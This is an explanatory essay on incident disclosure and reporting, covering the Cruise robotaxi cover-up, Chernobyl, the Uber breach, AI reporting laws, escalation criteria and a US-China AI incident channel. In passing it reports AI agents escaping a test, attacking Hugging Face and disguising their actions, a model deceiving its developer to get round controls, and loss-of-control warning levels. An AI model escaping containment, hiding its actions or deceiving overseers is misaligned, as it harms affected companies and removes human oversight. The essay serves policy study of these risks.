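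A company may withhold information to protect an investigation, or because attackers could use a description of an unfixed flaw to exploit it. But if it does, other companies with the same flaw won't know to look for it, and one of them may have evidence the first company lacks, as Hugging Face did in July.

Anything that staff write about an incident could turn up in a lawsuit, so a company's lawyers may advise them to write little and show it to few people. A regulator then can't compare the incident with similar ones elsewhere, and the company's own engineers may not hear what their colleagues have found.

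Managers may also withhold information because they fear the public will panic, a fear behind much of what researchers call elite panic. People who could protect themselves or report missing money are then left uninformed.

Outsiders can rarely tell why an organisation is withholding information. A company that fears a lawsuit can say it is still investigating, which may be true for the first few hours.

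### The Cruise robotaxi crash

At about 9:29 pm on 2 October 2023, a driver in San Francisco hit a woman who was crossing against a red light, and fled. The impact threw her in front of a driverless car operated by Cruise, a company mostly owned by General Motors (GM). The Cruise car ran over her and stopped. Its software wrongly classified the collision as a side impact, after which it was programmed to pull over. So the car drove forward again at about seven miles an hour and dragged her roughly 20 feet. She survived with severe injuries.

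According to *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024), the software lost track of the woman after the first car hit her, and it did not detect her under the robotaxi although a camera showed part of her legs. A rule requiring the car to wait for a remote operator's confirmation before moving would have prevented the dragging. Pulling over was a safety measure, but it did harm because nothing checked the explanation that triggered it. Cruise wrote in a blog post that its car had "unavoidably" struck the woman, but *Lessons* found several ways it could have avoided hitting her at all.

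Cruise and GM hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate how Cruise had dealt with regulators and the press. The firm interviewed 88 people, and Cruise filed the report with California's utilities commission (Cruise, 2024). It describes Cruise fighting a rumour after the first news stories blamed its car and left out the other driver, as the fire department's statement had done. One executive wrote "We are under siege" that night.

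At 12:16 am, communications staff drafted a line for reporters saying that the car "came to a complete stop immediately after impacting the struck pedestrian". They believed it, but nobody had checked. A contractor at the scene had photographed a trail of blood. He usually posted his pictures to colleagues, but this time he was told to bring his phone back instead. He thought this was to protect the woman's privacy. The car's complete video was ready at 2:14 am, but staff were not notified until 6:28. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (2024) concludes that remote operators in Arizona seemed to know of the dragging almost at once, while Fortune (2024) reported that the inquiry could not establish exactly what they saw.

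At 3:45 am an engineering director worked out from technical data that the car had probably moved with the woman underneath, and posted this in a channel with 77 colleagues. Senior leaders discussed it at 6:45 and decided not to change the company's public statement because, one participant recalled, editing it would damage their credibility. Staff kept giving reporters the false line into the afternoon, and removed it from their notes only on 13 October, after a company lawyer objected.

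What officials learned depended on which meeting they attended:

| Audience | What Cruise gave them on 3 October | How they learned of the dragging |
|---|---|---|
| Reporters | The false line, and a video that ended too early | From a local politician, in a Forbes article on 6 October |
| NHTSA, the federal road safety regulator | A briefing with a faulty video connection, the complete video by upload, then a written report that omitted the dragging | From the uploaded video |
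| California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) | A briefing; the two sides dispute which video they saw | From another government agency, according to the DMV |
| San Francisco's transport, police and fire departments | The complete video, played without trouble | During the meeting |

Also on 3 October, Cruise's engineers asked whether the company should take its cars off the road until they had a fix. The chief executive and the chief operating officer decided that the data did not justify doing so. They may have been right, but the DMV, which could have overruled them, did not know about the decision. The cars kept driving in San Francisco for three more weeks.

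On 24 October the DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits, citing the car's behaviour and the company's failure to disclose it. Cruise then halted its driverless cars everywhere and recalled 950 of them for a software fix. Eleven employees who were directly or indirectly involved in the briefings left the company. NHTSA fined Cruise $1.5 million in September 2024 over its incomplete reports, according to *Cruise fined $500K for submitting a false report*, and a criminal fine of $500,000 followed in November. A month later GM stopped funding the robotaxi business.

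### Concealment or poor communication

Quinn Emanuel found no proof that anyone at Cruise had meant to mislead regulators. It blamed poor leadership and a belief that "the video speaks for itself", which led staff to play the video and wait for questions. In the criminal case, however, the company admitted that it had given NHTSA a false record "with the intent to impede, obstruct, or influence the investigation", according to *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation* (U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California).

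Neither document settles what individuals intended. Quinn Emanuel worked for Cruise and GM and interviewed no regulators. Smith (2024), in *On Cruise's Crash (and Quinn's Report)*, points out that the firm wrote nothing about GM's internal discussions. Cruise had a reason to accept the prosecutors' wording, because its admission was part of a deal that spares it a trial if it meets certain conditions for three years.

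The evidence of deliberate concealment is strongest for the press, because leaders knew by seven in the morning that the line was false and let staff keep using it. The evidence for NHTSA is mixed. A senior lawyer who had to approve the first written report had called the car's second movement the "biggest issue candidly" in a meeting that morning. But the paralegal who drafted the report had not heard about the dragging, and Cruise had sent NHTSA the complete video about an hour before filing, which is evidence against deliberate concealment. Poor communication could explain much of the DMV briefing, although employees reported, mostly second-hand, that a colleague had said it was lucky the officials had not noticed.

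The San Francisco officials, who saw the video without interruptions, noticed the second movement themselves and asked about it, and Cruise's staff answered. At the other briefings, one spoken sentence would have been enough to disclose the movement.

### Chernobyl and Uber

The reactor at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, exploded at 1:23 am on 26 April 1986. Buses began evacuating Pripyat, a town of nearly 50,000 people about three kilometres away, at 2 pm the next day, more than 36 hours later. Secrecy explains only part of the delay. The plant's managers first told Moscow that the reactor was intact, and most of their radiation meters could not measure such high levels. Officials then argued over whether the expected doses justified an evacuation, and the buses had to come from elsewhere. But the town's radio broadcast nothing about the accident until about an hour before the buses left.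 Officials could have told residents to stay indoors with the windows shut while the argument was still going on.

On the morning of 28 April, a radiation alarm went off at the Forsmark nuclear plant in Sweden, about 1,100 kilometres from Chernobyl. Staff suspected a leak from their own reactors because nobody had told them of any other source. Measurements elsewhere and the wind direction soon pointed to the Soviet Union. Moscow at first denied knowing of an accident, but that evening Soviet television broadcast a statement of a few sentences. The next day the American news agency UPI reported 2,000 deaths, citing a source in Kyiv. The official count was two, and about 30 people died in the first few months. But after three days of silence and denial, few foreigners would have believed the official number.

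The lack of warnings at home did more harm than rumours abroad. Children drank milk contaminated with radioactive iodine, and doctors later diagnosed thousands of thyroid cancers in people exposed as children. A prompt warning about milk would probably have prevented many of these cancers.

Uber's managers faced far less uncertainty. In November 2016 two hackers told the ride-hailing company that they had copied its data, which covered about 57 million passengers and drivers. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) was already investigating Uber over an earlier breach, and the chief security officer, Joe Sullivan, had testified to the commission ten days before. Uber paid the hackers $100,000 through a programme meant to reward people who report security flaws, and had them sign an agreement that falsely stated they had taken no data.

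Uber's new chief executive disclosed the breach a year later. Uber paid American states $148 million, and in 2022 a jury convicted Sullivan of obstructing the FTC and concealing a crime. According to prosecutors, the hackers went on to attack other technology companies after Uber failed to report them. Uber's silence denied those companies a warning that could have helped them prepare.

### What people believe in the meantime

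In *The Psychology of Rumor* (1947), Gordon Allport and Leo Postman proposed that the amount of rumour depends on the importance of the subject multiplied by the ambiguity of the evidence. Nobody has measured either factor well enough to test whether they multiply, and later researchers gave more weight to anxiety. The idea is still useful in an incident, because a company can often make a serious event less ambiguous, even though it can't make it unimportant.

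On the morning of 22 May 2023, a fake photograph of an explosion near the Pentagon, probably made by an AI image generator, spread on social media. The earliest post that the news agency AFP found came from an account promoting the QAnon conspiracy theory, according to The New Arab. Dogwood reported that the Russian state outlet RT and an account posing as Bloomberg News repeated the claim. The S&P 500 share index fell about 0.3 per cent and quickly rebounded, according to Bloomberg Law's *Fake AI Photo of Pentagon Blast Went Viral, Tripped Stocks* (2023). The Pentagon's police and the local fire department had said in a joint statement, quoted by WSB-TV, that there was no explosion and no danger to the public, without speculating about who had made the picture.

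One widely shared post exaggerated the hoax's effect, putting the market swing at $500 billion when 0.3 per cent of the index was worth only about $100 billion. In April 2013 a false report from a trusted source had moved the market more. Someone took over the Associated Press's Twitter account and announced that an explosion at the White House had injured the president. *Opinion Dynamics and Price Formation* (2014) reports that American shares fell about 1 per cent within minutes, a loss of $130 billion, and recovered about as fast. The difference is what one would expect if traders weigh who is speaking, but two episodes can't isolate the effect of the source, since automated trading also played a part.

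A trusted source also started the "rogue AI drone" story, this time by accident. In May 2023 Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, told a London conference about a simulated drone that earned points for destroying missile sites. He said that when its operator forbade a strike, the drone killed the operator, and when trainers penalised that, it destroyed the communications tower. Headlines about a killer drone followed. Hamilton then said he had misspoken and had been describing a thought experiment, and the Air Force denied ever running such a simulation.

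In DefenseScoop's *What the Pentagon can learn from the saga*, the retired general Jack Shanahan, who once led the Pentagon's AI centre, said his impression was that corrections came quickly but did not undo the damage, because people who already distrusted the military replied that it could have happened. He wanted the Air Force to let Hamilton explain the idea to 20 reporters. Instead, it issued a short statement and did not take up a request to interview Hamilton.

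A larger misreading followed in January 2026, when Moltbook opened as a discussion site for AI agents. Within days, agents there appeared to have founded a religion, invented a private language and written manifestos against humanity. A cryptocurrency linked to the excitement rose 1,800 per cent. On 3 February, Fortune (2026) reported that a researcher had traced three of the most viral screenshots. Two led to people marketing messaging apps for AI, and the third showed a post that did not exist. Three days later, *Moltbook, the Reddit for bots, alarms the tech world* (Huamani, 2026), an Associated Press story that Fortune also carried, noted in its opening lines that some people seemed to be posing as agents, but the headline still described the agents as plotting to overthrow humans.

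*The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) estimated how much of the activity came from people. The agents' software activated them on a schedule, every four hours or more, so an agent left alone should post at fairly even intervals, and a person who prompts it will disrupt that pattern. Of 9,838 accounts with at least five posts, about 15 per cent were regular enough to look autonomous and 55 per cent were irregular enough to suggest human involvement. None of the six viral episodes that Li examined began with a clearly autonomous agent.

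Irregular timing is indirect evidence, since an unreliable server could also cause it. Li's separate analysis of the posts' content also did not match the timing. A 44-hour shutdown of the site provided a better test. A person had to reconnect each agent afterwards, and the accounts with irregular timing came back first, which is consistent with people running them closely. An MIT Technology Review article quoted in Schneier on Security's *On Moltbook* (2026) called the posts "more puppetry than autonomy". Some real agents were also talking to one another on the site, but their posts drew less attention.

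After stories like these, readers have some reason to doubt the next one, even if it is true. Six days after OpenAI disclosed that its models had attacked Hugging Face, *Suspicion Grows About OpenAI's Tale About Its Rogue Hacker AI* (Wilkins, 2026) described holes in the company's story. OpenAI had published few details by then, and later investigation confirmed the attack. The suspicion that OpenAI was leaving things out gained support in September, when Reuters revealed the episode on the German wiki. *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident* (MacDonald, 2026) notes that the company had not disclosed that episode.

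It can be rational to suspect a silent company. The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom showed in 1981 that if everyone knows a seller has the facts and could easily prove them, buyers should assume the worst when the seller keeps quiet. The argument is weaker early in an incident, when the company may not have the facts. Suppose 10 incidents in 100 are serious, and that companies announce a harmless cause as soon as they find it but never announce a serious one. If they have found the cause in half of all cases after a day, 55 companies are still silent, and 10 of those, or 18 per cent, have a serious incident. If they have found it in 90 per cent of cases after a week, only 19 are still silent, and 10 of those, or 53 per cent, have a serious incident. An honest company therefore looks more suspicious the longer it searches, unless it shows people what it has checked so far.

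### Do uncertain warnings cause alarm?

Officials often keep quiet because they expect that admitting uncertainty will frighten people or reduce public trust. Experiments suggest that they would lose little trust if they were precise about what they don't know. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) reports five experiments with 5,780 people, one of them on the BBC News website. Giving a number with a range around it reduced trust only slightly, while vaguer verbal statements that the number was uncertain reduced it more.

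An overconfident announcement can lose more trust later than one that admits doubt. Batteux, Bilovich and colleagues (2022) showed British adults an announcement about a COVID-19 vaccine, worded either with certainty or with some doubt, and then gave them information that contradicted it. Trust fell less among those who had read the version that expressed doubt. Joslyn and LeClerc (2012) found something similar with weather forecasts, in a task where people decided whether to salt roads. Those who saw the probability of frost made better decisions and trusted the forecast more than those who saw only a predicted temperature. This is relevant to false alarms, because a forecaster who gives a 30 per cent chance of frost is not wrong if none comes.

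Most of these people were sitting safely at a screen. Three Mile Island is a harder case because the people involved lived near the reactor. Two days into the accident, after contradictory reports about radiation, Pennsylvania's governor advised pregnant women and preschool children within five miles to leave. The advice covered a few thousand people, but about 144,000 left, according to a survey for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. Most left in an orderly way, so this was not panic in Quarantelli's sense. Uncertain warnings may cause overreaction when the danger is invisible and close, or people may have stopped believing the utility because its representatives had played the accident down. This case doesn't show which explanation is right, but only the second gives officials a reason to speak earlier.

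### When to wait, and what to say first

Temporary secrecy is sometimes right. Announcing an unpatched flaw helps attackers, while defenders may have no way to fix it yet. Security researchers therefore usually tell the maker first and publish later, and Google's Project Zero team normally allows 90 days. Investigators may also need to watch an attacker without being noticed. A quick explanation may also be wrong, like Cruise's "complete stop" or Anthropic's first account of what its models had believed.

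None of these reasons requires silence towards everyone. OpenAI told JFrog about the flaw in its internal service within a day or so of finding it, without making it public. The invoice company could speak in confidence to its cloud provider and the customers concerned. Managers can also write down at the outset what the secrecy protects and what event will end it, such as the release of a patch, and show the note to someone outside the team. Uber's managers would have struggled to write such a note honestly. Laws also set some disclosure deadlines that managers cannot choose for themselves.

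For everyone else, a first statement can be both early and safe if it leaves out the cause. At 2:45 am the invoice company might write to its customers:

> At 2:10 am we found our invoice agent contacting an internet address we had not authorised. We have cut its outside connections, so it is not paying invoices. We do not know the cause, and we have not yet checked whether any data left our systems. Please pay urgent bills by hand and do not connect another AI tool to the same inbox. If you changed your accounting system this week, please call us. We will write again at 6 am, even if we have nothing new.

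The message covers what staff know, what they don't know, what customers should do and when they will hear more. It does not name a suspect or publish the address, because either could mislead customers or help an attacker. It avoids the common phrase "no evidence that data was stolen", which readers take to mean that someone has checked. The request for a phone call may reach the one customer who can explain what happened. Because the company has promised an update at six, customers have no reason to infer anything from its silence before then.

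Cruise could have done the same at one in the morning by saying that another driver had hit the woman first and that it was still examining what its own car did afterwards. Its leaders would then have needed to add the missing details at 6:45, but they would have had nothing false to retract.

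## Reporting rules, response plans and lines between governments

The invoice company sends its 2:45 message to its customers, and AI law would probably not require it to tell anyone else. Legislators have written AI reporting rules for companies that develop the most powerful models and for sensitive uses of AI such as hiring and medical care. A company that uses an agent to pay invoices fits neither category, though data protection law would apply if personal data had leaked.

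Reporting rules mainly address concealment. A company with a legal deadline can't easily keep quiet for a year as Uber did, and a regulator that hears from several companies may notice that they have the same problem. Four sets of rules matter most for advanced AI:

| Rules | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient | Near misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Death; serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breach of fundamental rights law | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for infrastructure | National market surveillance authority | Not covered |
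| EU code of practice, most powerful general-purpose models | The same harms, or a serious cybersecurity breach such as theft of a model's weights | 2 days for infrastructure; 5 for a cybersecurity breach; 10 for a death; 15 for other harms | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | No separate duty, but a report should include data on related near misses |
| California's SB 53, since January 2026 | Death or injury from stolen weights or loss of control; harm from a catastrophic risk; a model that deceives its developer to get round controls and so shows a greater catastrophic risk | 15 days; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | Office of Emergency Services; in imminent danger, a suitable authority such as the police | Only the deception clause applies without harm |
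| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Nearly the same as California's | 72 hours | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | As in California |

The AI Act's rules for high-risk systems have little practical effect yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the duties for these systems to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. The code of practice details a separate duty, which already applies to the most powerful general-purpose models. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) explains that companies can choose whether to sign the code, but those that don't must show in some other way that they comply with the Act.

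None of these deadlines would have made much difference in July, because OpenAI told the public the day after it realised that its models had attacked Hugging Face. The harmful delay came in the eight weeks before that, when staff had seen warnings and let the tests continue. A deadline that starts when a company recognises an incident doesn't help if the company fails to recognise it.

California's law might not have covered the attack. Nobody died or was injured, so only the deception clause could apply, and it excludes evaluations designed to elicit deception. OpenAI could argue that a hacking test with the safeguards off was such an evaluation. The state could answer that the test was supposed to measure hacking rather than deception.

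Short deadlines also force the people who understand an incident best to write the report while they are still containing it. They may give an explanation that turns out to be wrong and then feel bound to defend it, as Cruise's leaders did. The European code reduces this problem because the first report can be brief and the final one is due within 60 days of the incident's resolution.

### The European inquiries

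By mid-October 2026 the European Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they contain and test their models, according to The Next Web. On 4 December Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies as soon as that month. Since August the Commission has had the power to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale in the EU, and fine providers up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

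Some lawyers argue that the AI Act does not apply to the escapes, because it exempts research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market. But the exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, and an agent inside another company's servers is plainly outside the laboratory. The companies could reply that the Act defines real-world testing as something a developer sets up to gather data, and that nobody set up the escapes. The Commission can point to its 2025 guidelines, which treat a model's lifecycle as starting with its main training run, so the duty to manage serious risks begins before release. The exemption is also weaker for any model that was already on the market when the company tested it.

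The Commission's reading seems better suited to the danger. If the exemption covers everything before release, developers would not have to report to regulators while they know least about what a model will do.

An investigation could still discourage the next disclosure. Anthropic searched its own records in July without a legal order and published what it found within nine days. If the main result is a formal investigation, another company might decide not to search. To prevent this, the code of practice states that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. The Commission could go further by reducing fines for companies that come forward quickly.

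### Reporting before anyone is hurt

A developer may detect the theft of its model's weights, but it can't see what the thief does with them. If the law requires a report only after a death or an injury, the developer may never learn that it had to report. This is one of the main findings of *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026), which sets out eight criteria for deciding whether an AI incident needs an international response and applies them to ten cases.

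Assessors apply the criteria in order. They first ask whether AI was a cause and whether the rules cover the case. They then immediately escalate three kinds of event, even if no one has been harmed: a model helping with weapons of mass destruction, theft of model weights, and a developer losing control of a model. For everything else, they consider whether the incident is part of a pattern, how severe the harm is, whether it crosses borders and whether it is irreversible. Last, they ask whether a near miss has revealed a weakness that other developers or countries share.

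Five of the ten cases warranted an international response, two warranted an alert and three warranted no action. One case that passed the immediate test was a spying campaign in which a group linked to China used Anthropic's coding agent. An exposed database at Moltbook, the discussion site for AI agents, warranted only an alert. Researchers reached about 1.5 million access tokens in under three minutes, but little harm followed.

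Gomez and colleagues would drop the requirement of confirmed harm when there is little time to intervene, severe and irreversible harm is likely, and no single party can see both the cause and the result. They also leave out intent because responders can rarely establish it early, a sensible choice for an ambiguous incident. Hugging Face could have reported the attack under such a rule without deciding whether a criminal, a state or a stray test was behind it.

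The study is weaker evidence that the criteria work, because the same team wrote them, applied them and judged the results, with no independent answers for comparison. The team also had to use judgement on severity. An international response normally requires level 4 out of 5, but the paper reports that two cases escalated on severity without reaching level 4 in any single category of harm. One of these involved sexualised images that users made with the chatbot Grok, at about 6,700 an hour. The study also does not measure how many harmless events would meet the same criteria.

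That last gap matters because authorities can also receive too many reports, especially of harms that occur continuously. OpenAI estimated that about 0.07 per cent of weekly ChatGPT users, or roughly 500,000 people, show possible signs of psychosis, mania or suicidal thinking. If a rule counted this as a cross-border incident, it would trigger every week, but ignoring it would hide a real problem. Gomez and colleagues suggest borrowing from banks, which raise an alarm when fraud losses rise well above their usual level. Nobody yet has a reliable baseline for most AI harms, though, and developers would have to agree on categories before setting one.

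Suppose a regulator receives 20 reports a week, two of them serious, and has enough staff to investigate all 20. A looser reporting rule adds one serious report and 199 harmless ones each week. If staff pick 20 of the 220 at random, they will find about one serious incident a month instead of two a week. The looser rule helps only if somebody can sort the reports quickly.

Companies over-report when they are unsure of a threshold. After the EU's data protection rules took effect in 2018, Britain's data regulator received about 500 calls a week about breaches, and about a third of the callers decided after discussion that their breach did not need reporting. Fines can make this worse. The economist Előd Takáts showed in a 2011 model of money-laundering rules that banks facing high fines for failing to report will report so many harmless transactions that investigators can't find the criminal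 ones. Legislators who want early warnings about AI should therefore require companies to report only a few kinds of events before harm occurs, and avoid punishing every honest omission.

### What health and aviation reporting have achieved

The World Health Organization's (WHO) International Health Regulations require governments to report even a single case of smallpox, SARS, wild polio or a new type of human influenza within 24 hours of assessing it. For other events, officials answer four questions: Is the effect on public health serious? Is the event unusual? Could it spread abroad? Could it lead to restrictions on travel or trade? They must notify the WHO if at least two answers are yes.

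Thomas Haustein and colleagues tested this procedure in 2009 by sending ten invented events to the national officials who use it. On events that an expert panel considered notifiable, typically 82 per cent of officials agreed with the panel. On the other events only about half agreed, so the procedure catches most notifiable events but also produces many unnecessary reports. Emily Chan and colleagues found that the typical time from the start of an outbreak to its discovery fell from about 30 days in 1996 to about 14 in 2009. But the current regulations took effect only in 2007, and the internet was spreading throughout the period, so the rules explain at most part of the improvement.

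Governments that report promptly can suffer for it. In November 2021 South African scientists quickly announced a new coronavirus variant, later named Omicron, and within days many countries had banned flights from southern Africa. An AI developer might similarly fear that if it were the first to report a flaw, it would have to withdraw its model while competitors kept selling models with the same flaw.

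Aviation deals with this fear by protecting the person who reports. On 1 December 1974, the crew of a TWA airliner misunderstood their instructions, descended too early and flew into a mountain near Washington, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the ground. United warned its own pilots, but there was no system for warning pilots at other airlines.

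NASA has run a confidential reporting system for the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) since 1976. NASA has no power to punish pilots, and it removes names from the reports before sharing the lessons. The FAA normally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the pilot reported it within ten days. Reports of accidents and crimes are not protected.

The best evidence that protecting people who report mistakes increases reporting comes from Denmark. After a 2001 law protected air traffic controllers who reported their own mistakes, reports rose from about 15 a year to more than 900. It is harder to establish whether this prevented crashes. Flying has become far safer since the 1970s, but better aircraft and training explain much of that, and nobody has compared safety with and without the reports.

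For AI, this protection suits engineers better than companies. The on-call staff who advised on 27 June that the hacking test could continue might explain their reasoning more freely if they knew they would not lose their jobs for it. But a company that could escape all liability by filing a report would have less reason to prevent the next incident.

### Response plans and warning levels

Response plans address a different problem, confusion over who may act and how much evidence they need. OpenAI's employees had this problem in June, when nobody was clearly responsible for an agent that was both a safety and a security concern. Somani and colleagues recommend that developers write escalation procedures, practise them regularly, and prepare containment measures that work fast and can be adapted. They also recommend that governments agree with developers on what counts as loss of control,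 track large computing resources, consider mandatory reporting and protect employees who raise concerns. Such protection might have helped the two OpenAI employees who warned executives before the escapes.

Somani and colleagues warn that ordinary security tools may not be enough and that containment could fail if an AI has already gained control of significant resources. A plan can also do harm if people trust it too much. Staff with a written procedure for a malfunction may follow it during an attack because it is the one they have.

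A plan also needs an agreed way to describe how serious a situation is. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues proposed a set of warning levels for this purpose for the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank. At level 0, nobody has observed any warning signs, and at level 1, they appear only in research or controlled tests. Level 2 means isolated incidents in ordinary use, and level 3 means consistent patterns across different uses. Level 4 involves widespread incidents, concealment or measurable harm, and at level 5, people's controls have fundamentally failed. The step from level 3 to level 4 depends on whether people can still reverse what is happening, according to the institute's *An AI Loss of Control "Warning Shot"* (2026).

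The July attack is hard to place on this scale. It began in a test, which suggests level 1. OpenAI contained it, which suggests level 3 at most. But the agents disguised some of their actions and did measurable harm, which are signs of level 4. Officials who already disagreed about what to do could each cite a different level to support their position. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues take no position on the current level, and they acknowledge that systems may already be in wide use by the time anyone recognises level 4. They leave specific countermeasures for later publications.

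Warning levels are also easier to raise than to lower. The United States used a five-colour scale for terrorism from 2002 to 2011, and the national level never fell below yellow, the middle colour. Officials are blamed if they lower the level and an attack follows, but not for leaving it alone. The government then replaced the colours with alerts about specific threats.

China has a national emergency system that could cover AI incidents. Its Emergency Response Law divides emergency work into prevention, monitoring, response and recovery, and since February 2025 the national emergency plan has listed AI security alongside earthquakes and epidemics. In September 2025, a Chinese standards committee issued guidelines for AI services. They use the same four phases and list ten types of incident and four levels of severity.

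Zhang and colleagues propose filling in the first two phases with frontier safety policies, in which a developer commits to specific safeguards if its model reaches a dangerous level of ability. The response phase would include suspending a model and cutting off its computing power, and the recovery phase would include reviews that don't assign blame. The advantage is that provincial officials, ministries and companies already know the system. Because companies don't always keep voluntary commitments, Zhang and colleagues want regulators to make them mandatory. Eight of 20 companies that promised in Seoul in 2024 to publish such policies had not done so, and in February 2026 Anthropic dropped a commitment to pause development.

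Experience in public health suggests that a fast reporting system can also fail because people are afraid to use it. After the SARS epidemic of 2003, China built a network through which hospitals could report unusual infections directly to Beijing. According to a 2020 investigation by The New York Times, local officials in Wuhan kept cases out of the network in the first weeks of COVID-19 because they were afraid to send bad news to their superiors.

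In its advice on OpenClaw, an AI agent that spread quickly through Chinese offices in early 2026, an industry alliance tells organisations to shut down, handle, trace and correct any risk as soon as they discover it. Organisations that follow these steps literally could destroy the evidence they need for tracing, so a graded shutdown pauses a system before stopping it.

### Whether drills improve decisions

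Nearly every plan recommends exercises, but there is little good evidence that they improve real decisions. A 2017 review of health emergency exercises by Elena Skryabina and colleagues found that participants usually felt more knowledgeable and confident afterwards, but few studies followed participants into an actual emergency. The Institute for Security and Technology ran two exercises on loss of control and found that policymakers and technical experts understood the risk very differently, but this doesn't show that the exercises would improve their later decisions.

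The strongest experimental evidence is for written checklists. Alexander Arriaga and colleagues (2013) put 17 operating-room teams through 106 simulated surgical crises. Teams missed 23 per cent of the critical steps when they worked from memory and 6 per cent when they had a checklist. These crises were simulated, and medicine has well-established steps to list, whereas nobody has managed enough AI escapes to know which steps matter. Even so, a tired engineer at 2:20 would probably be less likely to forget to save the logs if she had a checklist.

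Training people to recognize threats has worked less well. In an eight-month study of more than 19,500 employees at a California health system, security training reduced the rate at which people fell for fake phishing emails by only 1.7 percentage points. People who dismiss an early warning also fail to recognize a threat, so annual training on AI incidents may do little to prevent such dismissals.

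Drills can also teach the wrong habit. Operators at Three Mile Island followed their training and guarded against overfilling the reactor while it was running dry. If every AI exercise ends with the discovery of a rogue system, as RAND's did, participants may learn to expect one. Organisers could avoid this by making some scenarios harmless faults, some attacks and some real escapes, and by scoring players on what they checked. They should also keep exercise messages off live systems, since a drill caused the false missile alert in Hawaii.

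### Crisis lines since 1963

Direct lines between governments are meant to reduce the risk that one country will mistake another's accident for an attack. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, American officials needed nearly 12 hours to receive and decode one of Nikita Khrushchev's long messages. In June 1963 the American and Soviet governments agreed to set up a direct line. It carried text rather than speech so that each side could translate carefully and think before replying. Operators have tested it every hour.

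President Johnson and the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, used the Moscow-Washington hotline during the Arab-Israeli war of June 1967. When Israeli forces attacked an American ship, the USS Liberty, Johnson sent word that the aircraft leaving an American carrier were going to investigate. Soviet commanders might otherwise have thought the aircraft were joining the war. Two days later Kosygin used the hotline to threaten military action unless Israel stopped its advance, so a crisis line can also speed up escalation.

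The accidents agreement of 1971 was better suited to ambiguous incidents. It requires each side to notify the other immediately of any accidental, unauthorised or unexplained event that could involve a nuclear detonation and create a risk of war. Each must also report unidentified objects detected by its warning systems, or interference with those systems, if they could create such a risk. Neither side has to know the cause before notifying the other. But a warning can still fail to reach the people who need it, as when Norway's notice of its 1995 rocket launch never reached the Russian radar crews.

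A hotline also doesn't help if the side that made the mistake doesn't use it. On 9 March 2022 India accidentally fired a cruise missile that flew deep into Pakistan, a nuclear-armed rival. The two armies had a hotline, but India did not use it to explain what had happened, and publicly acknowledged the accident two days later. Pakistan had tracked the missile and did not retaliate. The missile carried no warhead and killed nobody, which must have made restraint easier.

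The United States and Russia extended their arrangements to cyber incidents in 2013. The Obama administration used that channel in October 2016 to warn Moscow about interference in the American election. The line was designed to clear up misunderstandings, so it could do little with an accusation of deliberate conduct.

### The US-China AI channel

American and Chinese officials first held formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. The United States sent technical experts, while China sent political and foreign policy officials, according to Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* says the arrangement did not continue after the American administration changed.

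The idea returned on 20 September 2026, when the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, proposed a system for the United States and China to notify each other of AI incidents that could threaten national security. Two days earlier, CNN had reported a false alarm involving a chatbot. According to the retelling in Huxiu's Chinese commentary *中美AI具体谈了什么？* (2026), an American military analyst had asked a chatbot that spring about a Chinese cargo ship, and the chatbot wrongly reported that the ship was carrying nuclear components to Iran. Aircraft were already in the air for a boarding operation when a senior analyst reread the report and found it baseless. The Pentagon did not comment, and neither government has linked the case to the proposed system.

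A hotline would probably not have prevented that boarding. The Americans believed the report, so they did not know they had an accident to announce. A call to Beijing could have helped only after someone had checked the explanation, for instance by clarifying why aircraft had approached the ship.

Later that week Washington and Beijing announced that they had agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both announcements, which are almost identical except that the White House calls the technology "super intelligence". The governments also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

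The channel had probably not begun working by early December. Bessent said on 10 November that the two sides had agreed to establish it, as reported in *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public statement about who would staff it or what would follow an alert. Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, where Xi called for closer coordination on AI's security risks and for AI to stay under human control, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). Bessent said afterwards that the presidents had agreed humans should be involved in military decisions made with AI, but he announced nothing new about the channel, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that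 military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The presidents are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

The governments have published no definition of what should trigger an alert. American officials have spoken of "serious incidents", but Huxiu reports that the two sides disagreed in September over who decides what is serious and whether one side could set the threshold alone. A country that decides for itself can always find a reason to wait. The 1971 agreement also left room for judgement, but a possible nuclear detonation is easier to recognise than a serious AI incident. A short list of triggers would help, as it does for the WHO. It could begin with an AI agent entering the other country's government or infrastructure networks without permission, and a model copying itself to computers there.

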